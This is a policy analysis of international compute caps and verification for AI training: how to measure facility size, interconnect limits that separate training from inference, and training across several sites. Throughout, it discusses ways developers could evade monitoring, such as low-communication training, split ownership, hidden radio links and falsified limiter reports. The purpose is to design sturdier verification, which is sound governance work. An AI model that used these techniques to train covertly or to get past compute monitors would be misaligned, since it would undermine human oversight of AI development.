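The idea of a "global compute cap" is older than any of these three. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing, initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate development from 10^21 FLOP. Governments would review these thresholds every year. They would also report where they had large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty would not limit the size of these concentrations.

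Two years later, Scher and colleagues proposed a ban with the same threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, would allow a thousand times as much.

### Political standing

No treaty caps the size of a single AI computing site. The closest official measure was a 2023 reporting rule that the United States has since revoked.

A US Senate bill, S. 4214, proposes a moratorium on data centres. It would apply directly to facilities, but it would stop construction rather than set a maximum size. A general moratorium could block a new site a tenth as large as Colossus 2 while Colossus 2 kept running at 1,246 MW. CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that does not grow, promotes a "Limits to AI Act". This would cap the size of facilities only if its limits applied to each site rather than to the industry's total size or electricity use.

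In September 2026, people in the AI industry called on governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI, and President Trump rejected the idea. Pacing concerns the speed of AI progress, so governments could attempt it without limiting construction. Researchers who assessed the call supported some preparation for pacing but warned that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

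The treaty drafts depend more on relations between the United States and China than on any American bill. Aguirre thinks an agreement can work only after at least these two countries have each decided not to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have them lead the coalition, but judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to halt development. In November 2026, Trump and China's President Xi Jinping talked about joint guardrails for AI, which could mean something other than limits on hardware, such as rules on military use or an emergency hotline.

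## What should a cap count?

Koopmanschap and Barten show that the three proposals that limit hardware all set the limit in terms of computing speed. A treaty could instead count chips, memory, megawatts, floor area or network bandwidth. The choice of unit matters because hardware keeps improving, so a site can stay within a limit in one unit while growing several times over in another.

### Chips

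Chips are the easiest thing to count. An inspector can check serial numbers against a register, and manufacturers and customs offices have their own records. But a count doesn't measure how fast the chips are. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and the B200, from 2024, performs 2,250 trillion. A site could have become seven times as fast by replacing each A100 with a B200, with no change in its chip count. A cap on the number of chips would also give manufacturers a reason to make bigger ones. Cerebras already makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, which would count as one chip.

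A treaty would also have to define which processors count. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They leave the exact definition to an annex and rely on a cluster's total speed. American export rules show how hard that line is to draw. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that a fast enough general-purpose processor would need an export licence, although the regulators probably did not intend that.

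### Speed and number format

Speed comes closest to what the drafts are meant to limit, because it determines how long a training run takes. Regulators can calculate it by looking up the peak speed of each chip model and multiplying by the number installed. Exporters already add up the ratings of all the chips in each item and declare the total on the licence application, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulations.

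Peak speed is the safer basis for a cap, even though it overstates what a site achieves. If the treaty counted only the speed in use, an owner could keep chips idle and switch them on later.

Defining an operation is the harder problem, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which double the figure again by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

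Executive Order 14110, the American reporting rule of 2023, set the reporting threshold at 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" but did not specify a number format (Federal Register, 2023). That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 51,000 at 8 bits, or 25,000 at the sparse 8-bit speed. The Commerce Department's more detailed proposed rule excluded sparse speeds but still did not choose between 8 and 16 bits (Federal Register, 2024).

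The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had already solved this problem for individual chips. Its 2022 export controls used trillions of operations per second, and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with Total Processing Performance (TPP):

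TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, without sparsity. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. For an H100:

16-bit: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is almost the same whichever number format is used to calculate it, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different one. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a B200 has 36,000. Scher and colleagues use TPP to define the H100-equivalent, so their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is a TPP of 253,184.

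Two clusters with the same TPP can still train at different speeds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 50 A100s and 16 H100s as nearly equal at 16 bits. But the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so the H100s can train about twice as fast if the developer uses 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues address part of this problem in their limits on training runs by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot fit more operations under the limit by switching to 8 bits.

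China's official statistics use a different unit, converting all capacity to peak speed with 32-bit numbers, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Operators report every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random. So the two governments whose agreement matters most both have experience counting speed, but they would need a common unit. No single conversion factor would work, because chips differ in how much faster they run at 16 bits than at 32.

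Formulas for speed also go out of date. The United States dropped an earlier one in 2006 because it had not kept up with computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula gave similar scores to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised machines that mattered much more for national security.

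### Power

Power use is harder to hide than chips, and an electricity meter records it directly. Provincial authorities in China already inspect data centres' electricity meters. A site with its own gas turbines, such as Colossus 2, may have no utility bill to check. However, its fuel deliveries leave a record, and analysts can estimate its power use without entering the site.

A power cap allows more computing capacity as chips become more efficient, and the next table shows how quickly that capacity grows. The table uses Nvidia's rated power for each chip and assumes that servers, storage and switches add the same proportion to that power as they do for the H100.

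| Chip | Year | Rated power | Trillion FLOP/s per watt (16-bit) | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 0.78 | 37,000 | 272 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 1.41 | 67,000 | 150 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 106,000 | 94 |

A cap of 100 MW would have allowed almost three times as much computing in 2024 as in 2020, a rise of about 30% a year. The treaty would have to lower the cap by 23% each year to hold computing speed steady despite that growth. The gain from A100 to B200 is nearly sixfold if the newer chips use 8-bit training. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents allows the same speed whichever chips the owner buys, and better chips only reduce the electricity bill.

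Owners could also get more computing under a power cap without waiting for new chips. A chip does more computing per watt when it runs below its rated power, so a rich owner could install extra chips and run them all more slowly. The treaty would have to specify whether the cap counts installed capacity or consumption, and whether it includes cooling.

Small differences in wording would matter too. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data centre project as one needing more than 100 MW of new load for AI. The order is meant to speed up permits, so builders have a reason to exceed that threshold. A 100 MW cap on "new load" would instead give them a reason to expand an existing campus 99 MW at a time.

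### Floor area and network bandwidth

Satellites can measure a building's area, but area is a poor measure of the computing power inside, and estimates based on it quickly go out of date. By Rahman's figures, an Nvidia rack system with 32 GH200 chips reaches 32 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and its successor with 72 newer chips reaches 162 × 10^15, about five times as much in about the same floor space.

The United States has used physical size differently, to decide what counts as one machine. The accounting firm KPMG quotes a 2022 export rule that defines a supercomputer as a system of at least 100 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or 200 × 10^15 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres by 15 with a four-metre ceiling. Under the literal wording, an owner could avoid the definition by spacing the racks further apart.

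Of the possible measures, only network bandwidth shows whether chips can work closely together. But it is also the easiest to change after an inspector leaves, since an owner can add cables and switches to chips already in place. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce a bandwidth limit when the chips are sold, because the seller does not control how the buyer will connect them. Normal network speeds are also rising, as at Microsoft's newest sites, so a fixed limit would become stricter relative to ordinary equipment. Whether a bandwidth limit could block training is a separate question from whether it can define a site's size.

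### The memory gap

A limit on speed alone leaves memory uncontrolled. This matters most when someone trains a model across many small clusters with slow links between them, because each cluster usually holds a full copy of the model. Training takes about 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter in Rahman's examples, so a cluster's memory limits the model's size.

Rahman, of MIRI, found that some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. The next table shows how many of each chip fit under the 16-chip line if only speed counts, and how many fit if the cluster's memory must also stay within 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the total for 16 H100s.

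| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips under the speed line | Their total memory | Chips under both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 7 | 1,344 GB | 6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 544 GB | 17 |

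The 50 A100s have three times the memory of the 16 H100s at almost the same speed. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, is a more extreme case. It runs at 148 trillion operations per second and has 96 GB of memory, so 106 of them would fit under the speed line with about 10,000 GB in total. Nvidia slowed the chip to comply with American export limits, which left it with an unusually large amount of memory for its speed.

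Rahman proposed the second threshold, 1,280 GB of memory, and the current draft treaty includes it. Under the draft, a cluster needs monitoring if its speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Rahman estimates, using a simulator, that this cuts the largest model an unmonitored cluster can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader could match the larger model's quality by training the smaller one for longer, but this takes more computing. It would require about five times as many clusters and, for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more money. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. Both cost figures are extrapolations, because the simulator is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model of up to 16 billion parameters.

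So the memory limit makes evasion more expensive and easier to notice, but doesn't prevent it. It puts little burden on honest owners. Rahman notes that a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, half the limit, and says that rendering farms would be exempt because their graphics cards use a different type of memory from AI chips. But the treaty's term is "accelerator memory", which could cover any type. If it does, 54 graphics cards with 24 GB each would exceed the limit. The broad wording does have an advantage, because a limit that counted only high-bandwidth memory would miss some newer AI chips that have none and keep their data on the chip itself.

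Manufacturers publish the memory size of their AI chips, so regulators can total memory as easily as computing speed. A memory cap goes out of date as developers learn to train with numbers that use fewer bits, which lets them fit more parameters into the same space. Owners could also get around the cap by moving part of the training data into the servers' ordinary memory, though this would slow training.

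### What counts as one facility?

Every measure so far assumes that inspectors know where one site ends and the next begins. The two most detailed texts answer that differently.

Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required owners to report the location and computing power of certain clusters. It covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected directly or through other machines by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and able to reach 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the words about a single data centre. Rahman attributes the 300-gigabit figure to the order, but it appears only in the proposal, which Commerce had not made final when President Trump revoked the order.

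Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are co-located, if they have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between servers, or if their owner has networked them to run workloads together. One of their examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

The next table shows how each text, read literally, applies to invented cases with 120,000 H100s in total. It uses 16-bit speeds, at which 60,000 chips fall below 10^20 operations per second and 120,000 exceed it.

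| Case | Order of 2023 | Proposed rule of 2024 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent campuses of 60,000 chips, joined by fast fibre | Two clusters, neither reportable, if each is its own data centre | One reportable cluster | One cluster |
| The same campuses with no link | Two clusters | Two clusters | Depends on whether neighbours are "co-located" |
| One building, two tenants with 60,000 chips each on separate networks | Two clusters | Two clusters | One cluster |
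| One networked hall, 12 owners with 10,000 chips each | One cluster, which no single owner possesses | One cluster, which no single owner possesses | One cluster |

The order has an obvious gap for adjacent campuses. A company could put a road through the middle of a large site and call the halves separate data centres, even with fast fibre under the road. The 2024 proposal closed that gap. But neither text specifies whether the network speed applies to a cable, a chip or a whole server. If it applies to each cable, an owner could escape the order by giving every H100 a 100-gigabit connection instead of the usual 400. The proposal would make evasion easier, because the owner would only have to reduce each connection to 200 gigabits. Scher and colleagues prevent this by adding up all the bandwidth between servers.

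But their 25-gigabit test is too broad for a cap. According to MIRI, they chose that speed because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Large data centres routinely have faster internet connections than this, so the test, read literally, could count two unrelated companies on different continents as one cluster. That does little harm in a monitoring rule, because each company would have to declare its chips anyway, but a cap with the same wording could treat much of the world's AI capacity as a single illegal facility.

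Counting only private links would be narrower, but it would still combine distant sites. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta have a dedicated connection, so they would count as one facility of about 1,005 MW and exceed a 1 GW cap, although neither site exceeds it alone. Negotiators would have to decide whether to limit sites or networks of sites. If they choose sites, a set distance between buildings would be a simpler test, though owners would build just beyond it.

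In **shared buildings**, the draft treaty counts all the chips together, regardless of who rents the space. Inspectors would find this easy to apply, but the first large tenant could use up the whole allowance. Under a cap of 12,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceXAI's 11,000 H100s in a shared Atlanta building would leave only 1,000 for all the other tenants. The American texts would count tenants separately if their networks were separate, so inspectors would have to confirm that no cable connected them.

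**Split ownership** is a bigger problem for the American texts. The order required a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, and 12 companies with a share each could all deny possessing one. Scher and colleagues make governments responsible for declaring every cluster on their territory, so dividing ownership would not avoid the declaration. A facility cap could take the same approach, which would also avoid having to decide whether Amazon, as owner, or Anthropic, as user, is responsible for the chips at New Carlisle.

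### Combining measures and revising them

Each measure leaves a gap that another covers, which is a good reason to use several. How a rule combines them matters as much as which ones it picks. The 2023 order applied only when three conditions were all met, so an owner could avoid it by not meeting one of them. The draft treaty covers a cluster that exceeds either the speed line or the memory line, so an owner has to stay under both to avoid it. American export rules now take a similar approach to chips going to China. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a chip qualifies for more lenient review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second.

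A facility cap would probably work best with speed in TPP as the main limit and memory as a second one. Power would be more useful as a check than as a limit. An owner who declares 44,000 B200s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, should need roughly 94 MW of IT power. If the meters show 150 MW, inspectors have a reason to look for undeclared chips.

The definitions would also need regular revision, judging by how long the existing ones lasted. BIS replaced its 2022 measure of chip speed after about a year. Commerce proposed changing the order's definition of a cluster after less than 11 months. MIRI added the memory line to its draft five months after publication, even though nobody was yet trying to evade the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the American order showed governments can run a reporting system based on computing power, but that nobody has tested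 such a system's accuracy against owners who want to cheat. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act allows officials to update its training threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

Scher and colleagues would let their international technical body propose new definitions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. That would be quicker than amending a treaty, but either country could block a change that hurt its own chip makers. Frequent changes would also be hard on builders, since a large site can take more than three years to finish and might be illegal by the time it opens. To reduce this risk, the treaty could fix the cap itself and let the technical body revise only the list of chips and their ratings. Builders would then know the cap in advance, and the technical body could add a new kind of chip to the list without reopening negotiations over the cap.

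## Can limits on the network inside a site block training but allow inference?

An interconnect limit would allow a large site but require the operator to divide its chips into small groups. Chips within a group would keep their fast links, but data would enter and leave the group only through a slow connection. Each group could still run a finished model for customers, but training one large model across many groups would take far longer.

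### Why training needs so much more traffic

At every training step, the copies of the model have to pool their corrections. Each copy's corrections form a gradient, which has one number for every parameter. A group that holds one copy sends out its gradient and receives the average of all of them. During inference, only requests and answers cross the group's boundary, and most are short pieces of text.

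Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, worked through the figures for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes (TB). A group has to send and receive that much at every step, which they assume takes about 10 seconds:

2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes / 10 seconds = 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

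For inference, they assume a rack of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training needs almost 200,000 times as much network bandwidth as inference. Under a limit of one megabyte per second in each direction, a single exchange of gradients would take more than 15 days. Both estimates are rough, but a hundredfold error in either would still leave a wide gap between training and inference.

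### From fixed sets to a speed limit

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". Manufacturers would build chips into small, tightly networked sets that owners could not easily connect to other chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted this to chips already in use. The operator would install network equipment with a physical switch between a normal setting of about 400 gigabits per second and a slow one of about one megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras could check the switch without seeing the operator's code, data or models. Governments could also adjust the limit as the rules changed. But a country leaving the agreement could restore the fast links just as easily.

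One example uses Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model for most of its training. The model's gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes (GB) and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds, so each group had to send and receive 131 GB per second. For inference, the same group would take in an estimated 40,000 tokens per second at most, or about 85 kilobytes per second.

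A developer trying to cheat would, however, use low-communication training instead of ordinary training. In this method, groups work alone for many steps and then exchange compressed updates. Scher and Thiergart assume the developer could exchange updates a hundredth as often and shrink each one to a hundredth of its size, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. They chose a limit of one megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, to make even that run about 100 times slower. The two reductions come from separate experiments on much smaller models or on fine-tuning, and nobody knows whether they would fully combine in a frontier run.

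The developer could also split the model's layers among the groups. The groups would then pass along intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this would process 12.5 tokens per second under their limit, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. By comparison, Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million tokens per second.

### The 2026 prototypes

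Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds, and the system raised an alert if traffic stayed too high. They propose that the inspector supply the program and set the limit, and that the operator install the program and certify that it covers every link between servers.

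| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Mixtral model | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Answering text requests with Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating one image every two seconds | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Video was easier to accommodate than images because the chips take so long to compute each clip. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 MB/s, with a further alert if more than 2 GB crosses the link within an hour. The alerts also caught a basic low-communication run in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps.

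Detecting a training run is easier than stopping it. Over a 1 MB/s link, the roughly 100 GB moved in total by the low-communication run would take 28 hours, while the more than 10 TB moved by the ordinary run would take almost four months.

The suggested limit of 1 MB/s also depends on the cluster being small. Generating one image per second, twice the tested rate, would push peak traffic above it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy rack of 72 chips needs 1.4 MB/s for text alone. They recommend tailoring the limit to each cluster's workload, so 1 MB/s is better treated as a result for four A100s than as a general limit for a treaty.

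Real sites would also be harder to measure. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that in one section of a working cluster for developing language models, the switches carried between 255 and 627 GB/s to and from the servers while a large job was running. A smaller job was using the same section, and the switch counters could not separate the two jobs' traffic. Inspectors would therefore need a meter at the boundary of each group, not just on the shared switches.

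Amodo, an engineering company, built a hardware prototype of such a limit in 2026. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it limits bandwidth at each tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's chips. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's work complements the prototype by measuring the training and inference traffic that the limit has to separate.

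### How tight should the limit be?

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much looser limit of one gigabit per second, or 125 MB/s, for a rack of 72 chips. The company, which develops technology for checking how AI chips are used, estimates that a busy rack needs 5–6 MB/s for incoming text, including encryption and other overheads. Requests with many images could need 30–60 MB/s.

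Its design adds two obstacles to make up for the loose limit. The first is the amount of memory that training needs. Lucid Computing assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters and that a cheating developer wants to train one with 60 trillion. During training, that model's parameters and the other values stored alongside them would fill the high-bandwidth memory of at least 36 racks, and most low-communication methods need a full copy of all this in each group. The developer would therefore have to split the model between racks. The second obstacle is a router that sends each incoming message to a randomly chosen rack. This makes splitting the model difficult, because one rack cannot reliably pass its results to the rack that holds the next layers.

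Lucid Computing estimates that the developer would need at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. It has not yet built or tested the design, and an AI model produced the calculations. The estimate also depends on who assigns racks to routers. If an operator could fill one router's whole section with racks holding the same layers, the random routing would have no effect, and the multiple could fall to about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to reshuffle the assignments regularly.

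The next table compares the three limits using the gradient that Llama's training groups exchanged every 6.2 seconds. The last column uses Scher and Thiergart's low-communication requirement of 13.1 MB/s.

| Proposal | Limit in each direction | Time for one ordinary exchange | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | 75 days | about 105 times |
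| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 9 days | about 13 times |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 1.8 hours | none |

All three limits would make ordinary training across groups impractical, but only the tightest would significantly hinder the low-communication run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training by about 100 times. Under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own figure falls well short of that.

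Lucid Computing does not claim to stop training of models that fit in one rack, but it says its limits would keep such runs from spreading efficiently across many racks. This claim is doubtful for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Every rack needs the same averaged update, so random routing does not interfere. A newer rack is nearly six times as fast as 128 H100s, which would raise the required bandwidth to about 75 MB/s, still below the limit. The looser design therefore mainly protects against training models much larger than today's.

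Tighter limits rule out more uses. Scher and Thiergart accept that some groups might have to stop generating images. Even Lucid Computing's limit comes with a rule that racks may only run inference. AI agents would have to search the web or run code on other machines and send the results back as new requests, and researchers would have to debug models interactively or fine-tune them elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that experiments account for much of the chip use at AI companies, and nobody has measured how much traffic those experiments need.

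### Keeping the owner from faking the readings

The July prototype runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that an average developer could easily falsify its reports. They see the software version as a voluntary measure that companies could adopt within a few weeks to build confidence. A treaty between rivals would need hardware that both sides trust. Lucid Computing suggests placing two limiters in series on each connection, one made by each side, so that traffic stays within the limit as long as at least one of them works correctly.

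A hidden connection would defeat any limiter. Scher and Thiergart warn that a link as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second or 500 times their limit, could let a group join a distributed training run. They would put each group inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and inspectors would also have to open the servers to look for undeclared network cards.

Network taps would reveal more than a speed limit can. A tap copies the traffic so that a trusted computer can check it against the work the owner declared. But Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered basic engineering questions about taps on the links between AI chips, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying after the tap splits it. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around such monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress.

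The number of devices is also a problem. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 limiters if each covered a rack of 72, or 25,000 if each covered a tray of four. Lucid Computing plans to test its limiter on two servers with 16 H100s in total, at a research institute whose experts will try to defeat it. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and the checks on their installation.

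### Loading a model

A group can't serve a model until someone copies the model into it. At Scher and Thiergart's limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. The prototype also exceeded 1 MB/s whenever it loaded a model, even for permitted inference.

Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating developer could use those windows to exchange updates, but each group would take about 28,000 steps on its own between windows, compared with 500 in the prototype's low-communication run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending models through a trusted server, which would check that the parameters are permitted before passing them on. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. A fast setting that worked only inwards would therefore be enough for loading and would keep groups from sending gradients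 out quickly.

### Training that stays within the limit

A limit on the network between groups of chips doesn't restrict training inside a group. A group large enough to serve a big model efficiently can also train a fairly big one, given enough time. The next table applies the earlier relation between chips and training time, assuming the chips run at 40% of peak speed. It uses 16-bit numbers for the H100s and 8-bit numbers for the newer rack that Lucid Computing describes.

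| Training run | One group of 128 H100s | One newer rack of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 months | 40 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 24 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 63 years | 11 years |

An interconnect limit could therefore be a strong barrier to training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. It could not enforce the ban that Scher and colleagues propose on training above 10^24 FLOP, because one modern rack could reach 10^24 FLOP in six weeks without sending anything to another rack.

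This weakness will grow if optical links make larger groups possible. A group of 1,000 chips as fast as those in the newer rack would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. Regulators could require smaller groups, but these would be less efficient at inference and might not hold the largest models. Eight H100s, for example, cannot run Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because most of its computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. The results that leave the group are mostly text. A central cluster could compute the updates, but it would have to send new parameters to every group, and a full set for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days at 1 MB/s.

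Partial fine-tuning avoids much of that delay. One method, LoRA, leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. An add-on with 0.1% as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 would take up 1.3 GB and could reach a group in 22 minutes at 1 MB/s. One such transfer per hour would not set off the prototype's alert for total traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method and leave open whether interconnect limits would work against them. Interconnect limits might therefore do little to enforce caps on post-training, such as the draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP.

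Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data. Developers may come to use most of their computing power to have models write training data for other models. This is inference, so the limit would not slow it down.

### The bandwidth test in US export rules

The United States has already tried limiting the bandwidth of individual chips. Its October 2022 export rules restricted sales of an AI chip to China only if the chip exceeded both a speed threshold and 600 GB/s of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 that computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 GB/s instead of 600.

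The export control agency BIS concluded that such modified chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test and restricted chips by their computing speed and their speed relative to chip area, so slower links no longer exempted a fast chip.

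The failure is weak evidence about the limits proposed for sites. The A800 kept two-thirds of the A100's bandwidth, and its 400 GB/s is 400,000 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for a server. The cut also affected the links inside a server, which an interconnect limit would not slow. But it shows how an owner or manufacturer will respond to a threshold set too high, and why low bandwidth alone should not exempt a chip from every other rule.

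Export policy has since moved further from limiting links between chips. In January 2026 BIS formalised a decision to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s, well above the 2022 threshold. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends a stricter version of the old approach, in which manufacturers would sell chips in fixed sets with deliberately slow outside connections to prevent unauthorised training.

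## How is one model trained across several sites?

Developers can train one model at several sites in two ways. In synchronous training, the sites exchange updates at every step, which requires very high-capacity dedicated fibre. In low-communication training, the sites exchange updates rarely, so much slower links are enough, but the resulting model may be slightly worse.

### Exchanging corrections at every step

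Synchronous training across sites works the same way as training within one. Each site holds at least one full copy of the model and processes its share of the batch, the text the model learns from in a single step. Every copy applies the same averaged gradient, so the resulting model is essentially the same as if it had been trained at a single site.

If the sites pass their gradients around a ring in both directions, each link carries about one full gradient each way per step. The exchange then takes:

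t = (P × b) / B + 5 × 10^-6 × d

Here t is the time in seconds, P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per gradient value, B is the bandwidth of each link in bits per second, and d is the length of the ring in kilometres. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds five microseconds.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a 16-bit gradient takes up 6.5 terabits, and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds. Keeping the exchange of gradients between sites to 5% of that time would require a link of about 21 terabits per second. If the exchange could run entirely in the background while the chips computed, about one terabit per second would be enough. Distance matters much less, because a 1,000-kilometre link adds ten milliseconds per round trip, less than 0.2% of the step.

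Links this fast are already on sale. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over dark fibre, which customers lease and connect to their own equipment. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026) gives the link's bandwidth as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds, nearly all of which is the travel time of light. The link could carry Llama's gradient in 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, depending on whether 136 terabits per second is the bandwidth in each direction or the total for both.

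### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a much larger, hypothetical case: data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring. Together the data centres would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

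The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The network it needs depends on step length, which depends on batch size. Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because beyond a certain size the extra text adds little to the accuracy of each correction. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments. At that batch size, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

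Each gradient would be about 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI gives each link six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Sending the gradient would take 0.19 seconds and the distance would add 0.024 seconds, so the exchange would take less than 5% of the step. At worst, the run would last five days longer than at a single site. The smallest site would have enough network ports for about 44 petabits per second, so its servers could use both of its links at full capacity.

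Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, and the chips would cost another $150 billion. But the estimate leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second. At an assumed $10,000 each, long-distance models would add about $3.5 billion, or 4% of the construction cost.

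The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the imagined run had to use batches that small, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen training by about 80% unless much of it ran in the background. The 5% figure therefore depends on extrapolating to batches far larger than DeepSeek-V3's.

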